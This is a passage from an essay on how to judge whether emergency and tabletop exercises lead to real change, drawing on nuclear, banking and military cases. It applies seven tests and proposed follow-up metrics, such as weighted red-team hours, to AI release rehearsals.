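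Emergency exercises at US nuclear power plants have stronger follow-up. Each plant holds a full exercise with state and local authorities about every two years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission assesses the plant's staff, and FEMA assesses the state and local response. If FEMA finds a weakness serious enough to cast doubt on the protection of the public, the authorities normally have about four months to correct it and show that they have done so. The operator can draft the scenario, but the Commission sees it in advance. The Commission also requires scenarios to vary over an eight-year cycle, including an accident with little or no release of radiation, so that staff do not learn to expect the same event each time.

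These exercises are also partly ceremonial. Everyone knows the date and can practise beforehand, and a grader checks whether people followed the plan, which does not prove that the plan would work. A release decision has no right answer, but graders could still assess the parts of the process that do, such as whether the board received the outside tester's result by the deadline in the company's own rules.

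### Seven tests of an exercise

The cases suggest seven questions that a director, an official or an auditor can ask about any exercise.

*Could the parties have failed?* Organisers should write down beforehand what would count as failure. A bad result must be possible, but the number of failures proves little by itself, since a well-prepared developer may pass a fair test. Bank supervisors' counterpart to the pre-mortem is reverse stress testing, which works backwards from a bank's failure to the conditions that would cause it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the technique matters most when nobody can list the dangerous scenarios in advance. In the invented case, the organisers could define failure as the directors voting on a general release without knowing of the 9. Working backwards, they may find that this could happen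 if one result arrived the day after the board's papers went out. That scenario is more useful than a dramatic cyber-attack because it is both likely and easy to prevent.

An exercise is more informative when someone other than the tested party writes the scenario. Joint Forces Command promoted the ideas that its own war game was supposed to assess. In the US bank test, supervisors set the scenario, and those who normally oversaw each bank gave advice but took no part in the analysis. An outsider may not know enough about a developer's business to write a believable scenario, so the arrangement used in nuclear exercises is a sensible compromise. The developer can supply a draft or correct the facts, while someone else decides how hard the exercise is and controls its budget.

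One test of an exercise is whether people with real authority took part. Only they can make commitments such as a director's promise that the board will define "release" or an official's promise that the regulator will explain its silence. Stand-ins would have to persuade someone else to fix the problem. But officeholders may also be more guarded, so their presence matters less for an early exploration than for an exercise that a company intends to cite as evidence of good oversight.

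*Did people record their positions before discussion?* None of these cases offers much evidence that this matters, and the argument for it rests mainly on the experiments on conformity and hidden information. Without such a record, an after-action report can present the final agreement as the view everyone held from the start. Van Riper's separate report shows how much an official account can omit, but he had to write it afterwards, on his own initiative. Sealed judgements would give every participant a chance to put their views on record.

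In an informative exercise, each finding gets an owner and a deadline, along with a budget if acting on it costs money. The US banks had deadlines of 30 days and six months, whereas the planners of Hurricane Pam had neither the money nor a firm date for finishing their work. A finding such as "The regulator should clarify its letter" will probably still be unaddressed a year later. A more useful version is "The official from the testing centre will answer the developer in writing by 31 January", because it gives the official a reason to act and lets others hold them to the date.

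*Was there a second exercise?* A second exercise shows whether the fixes made after the first one work. It should test the same weakness with a different scenario, because people who missed a late test result the first time will look out for another. Repeating a poor test adds little, as happened in Europe in 2011.

An exercise is less likely to be ceremonial if someone outside the organisation sees the result. An organisation that can keep an embarrassing finding to itself can also postpone acting on it, as the British government did after Exercise Cygnus. The outsider could be an auditor or another agency rather than the general public.

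The two most important of these seven questions are whether anybody could have failed and whether any finding has an owner. An exercise that nobody could have failed produces no findings, and if no finding has an owner, even an excellent exercise changes only the people who were in the room. The other five questions mainly affect how far an outsider should believe the result. All seven come from a few famous cases, and it is easy to see in hindsight which features mattered. A fairer test would be to score many exercises on these questions soon after they take place, then check years later which ones led to changes.

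### Applying the tests to exercises on AI

The table applies the questions to RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, CISA's June 2024 exercise, and what developers have said about their own rehearsals.

| Question | Robot Insurgency | CISA, June 2024 | Company rehearsals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the parties have failed? | No definition of failure reported, but serious gaps came to light | Not public | Not public |
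| Did an outsider write the scenario? | Yes, RAND | Unclear; CISA organised the exercise and would also take part in a real response | Not public |
| Did people with real authority take part? | Partly: 17 of the 50 were current or former officials | Partly: staff of companies and agencies, but their powers are not public | Executives in some cases, according to press reports |
| Did people record positions first? | No | Not public | Not public |
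| Did findings get an owner and a deadline? | None reported | Partly: CISA wrote a playbook | Not public |
| Was there a second exercise? | Several groups played it, but not to check repairs | Yes | OpenAI recommended at least one drill a year in 2023 |
| Did outsiders see the result? | Yes, in a published report | Only the playbook | No |

Robot Insurgency was informative for its players because they discovered, without a script leading them to it, that they did not know how to shut down only the dangerous systems. But no one in the room was responsible for solving that problem. Although RAND can recommend that the government find out how, it has no power to assign an official to do so by a deadline.

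Outsiders can't tell how demanding CISA's exercise was because its scenario is secret, but the exercise led to a playbook that companies can use. RAND's exercise would rank far higher than CISA's if judged only by the published reports, but lower if judged only by practical consequences.

Outsiders know too little about company rehearsals to judge whether they are informative or ceremonial. The table has gaps because companies have not published the information, which is weak evidence that the rehearsals lack substance. The outside auditors promised under the White House accord could ask each company the seven questions and report the answers to its board committee, even if the details of the exercise stay confidential.

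### Candour and disclosure

Participants speak more freely when they know their comments will be kept confidential, but confidentiality also lets the organisation hide what they said. Organisers have four main options, some better at encouraging openness and the others better at preventing concealment.

*Publishing nothing* protects candour best, and some secrecy is legitimate because attackers could exploit a detailed report, just as they could a detailed if-then plan. But in Millennium Challenge, confidentiality protected the institution more than the people who spoke up. Van Riper gave six copies of his report to senior leaders and never received a reply. He also emailed his concerns to colleagues, and the email soon reached a newspaper. In 2013, a researcher then at the National Security Archive, a private group that collects declassified documents, requested the report. The Pentagon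 released part of it eleven years later, after reviews by five agencies and long after the wars in which its warnings might have been useful (National Security Archive, 2024).

*A summary* can leave out names and technical details. Its weakness is that the organisation usually writes it. After an earlier game, the Command had claimed success for ideas that Van Riper thought had failed. He went to his colleagues partly because he did not want his name on another such announcement. To guard against this, the facilitator could write the summary, and any participant could add a short dissent that management may answer but not edit.

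*Full results* give outsiders the most to check. The Federal Reserve normally keeps bank examinations secret, but it published each bank's results in 2009 because it thought clarity would reduce uncertainty about the banks. It could do this without losing candour because supervisors had the power to demand the data. A release exercise depends on what people volunteer, so full publication would do more to reduce candour. CEBS also published each bank's results, along with its holdings of European government debt. This allowed investors to see what the banks owned and make harsher assumptions of their own, although it did not improve the scenario itself.

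*Reporting to the regulator alone* gives the findings to somebody who can insist on repairs, and keeps them from rivals and attackers. But the regulator is also a party to a release exercise. If its officials contradict one another about the ten working days during the exercise, nobody else will find out. The regulator could also use an honest admission against the developer. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, warns that a government body that collects safety reports could use them for surveillance or to punish a company that has fallen out of favour. Mehta proposes legal limits on how officials may use the reports, a rule against collecting more than they need, a mixed oversight board, and an expiry date that would end the scheme unless the legislature renewed it. Developers who watched the government's dispute with Anthropic in June 2026 will probably want such protections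 before they share anything embarrassing.

It makes more sense to handle each kind of material separately than to choose one option for all of it. The neutral facilitator can keep the sealed judgements and pass on only the patterns in them. Technical weaknesses can go to the regulator and to any other developer with the same problem. The public can learn when the exercise took place, who took part, who wrote the scenario, what would have counted as failure, how many findings there were and how many their owners resolved on time. This public information doesn't help an attacker, and it answers most of the seven questions. Companies might respond by recording only small findings that they can resolve quickly, so an outside evaluator should decide what counts as a finding, and the parties should agree at the start on a date when they will publish more.

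### Measuring what happens afterwards

Mehta's proposal, which appeared at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, contains the most specific follow-up measures for exercises on AI. It borrows from the rules banks have faced since the financial crisis. Developers, outside testers and others would report dangerous findings to a government coordinator, which would pass each report to a working group with a response already prepared, so responsibility for each problem would be settled in advance. Nobody has tried the proposal yet, and it covers models that developers use internally, though it might later extend to public releases.

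Exercises would test whether this system works, on four measures. Each has a counterpart in the invented case:

- time to triage: how long it takes to judge how serious a report is and send it to the right people (here, the time from the outside tester's message until somebody decides that the board must see it);
- mitigation uptake: how far people adopt the agreed protections (here, the share of rule changes in force three months after the exercise);
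- dwell time: how long a security compromise lasts before somebody ends it (here, how long the 20 vetted firms can use the model with the bypass still open);
- disclosure quality: how useful the reports are (here, whether the regulator receives the score, the test method and the open questions, or only a reassuring sentence).

Mehta would compare teams that use the new system with teams that respond as they do today. The comparison matters because a team may get faster through practice alone. Speed can also be a misleading measure. If management learns that evaluators time its messages to the board, it may forward every result within minutes, and the directors may stop reading them. Evaluators could check whether a director read a message by asking an hour later what it said.

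Another part of the proposal would attach an automatic consequence to weak testing. Mehta scores how thoroughly experts have attacked a model by adding up their hours, with two weights:

CRTH = Σ h × ι × α

Cumulative red-team hours (CRTH) is the sum of each evaluator's hours (h), multiplied by a weight for independence of up to 1 (ι) and a weight for access to the model (α). Full access counts as 1 and ordinary access from outside as 0.2. Suppose the outside tester in the invented case is fully independent and spent 100 hours with ordinary access, which gives 100 × 1 × 0.2 = 20. If the developer's staff spent 100 hours with full access and their independence weight is 0.5, they contribute 50, for a total of 70. The outside tester got the higher score out of the model despite much poorer access, which is a reason to grant better access before anybody relies on either result. Under the proposal,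 a low total would require stronger protections, such as tighter limits on which tools a model may use, so management could not quietly postpone responding to an exercise that ends with "we don't trust the tests".

Mehta calls the access weights placeholders. Companies could also inflate the hours by testing the same thing repeatedly, so the proposal would discount repeated work. For a separate measure of how much damage a model could do, it would require developers to disclose both their own figure and one based on standard rules, so that anyone entitled to see them could notice a gap. A developer in the invented case could likewise always report the 6 and the 9 together.

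Mehta also considers the objection that ratios and formulas borrowed from banking may look rigorous but give false assurance, since AI has no equivalent of a balance sheet that an accountant can check. Mehta answers that the measures are provisional and that pilot exercises can prove them wrong. This is only partly convincing. An exercise can show that a report took three days to reach the right person instead of the planned three hours, but not that a model with a total of 70 is safer than one with a total of 40, because the model in the exercise is fictional. Evidence for that would have to come from comparing real models' totals at launch with the weaknesses that users and attackers found afterwards.
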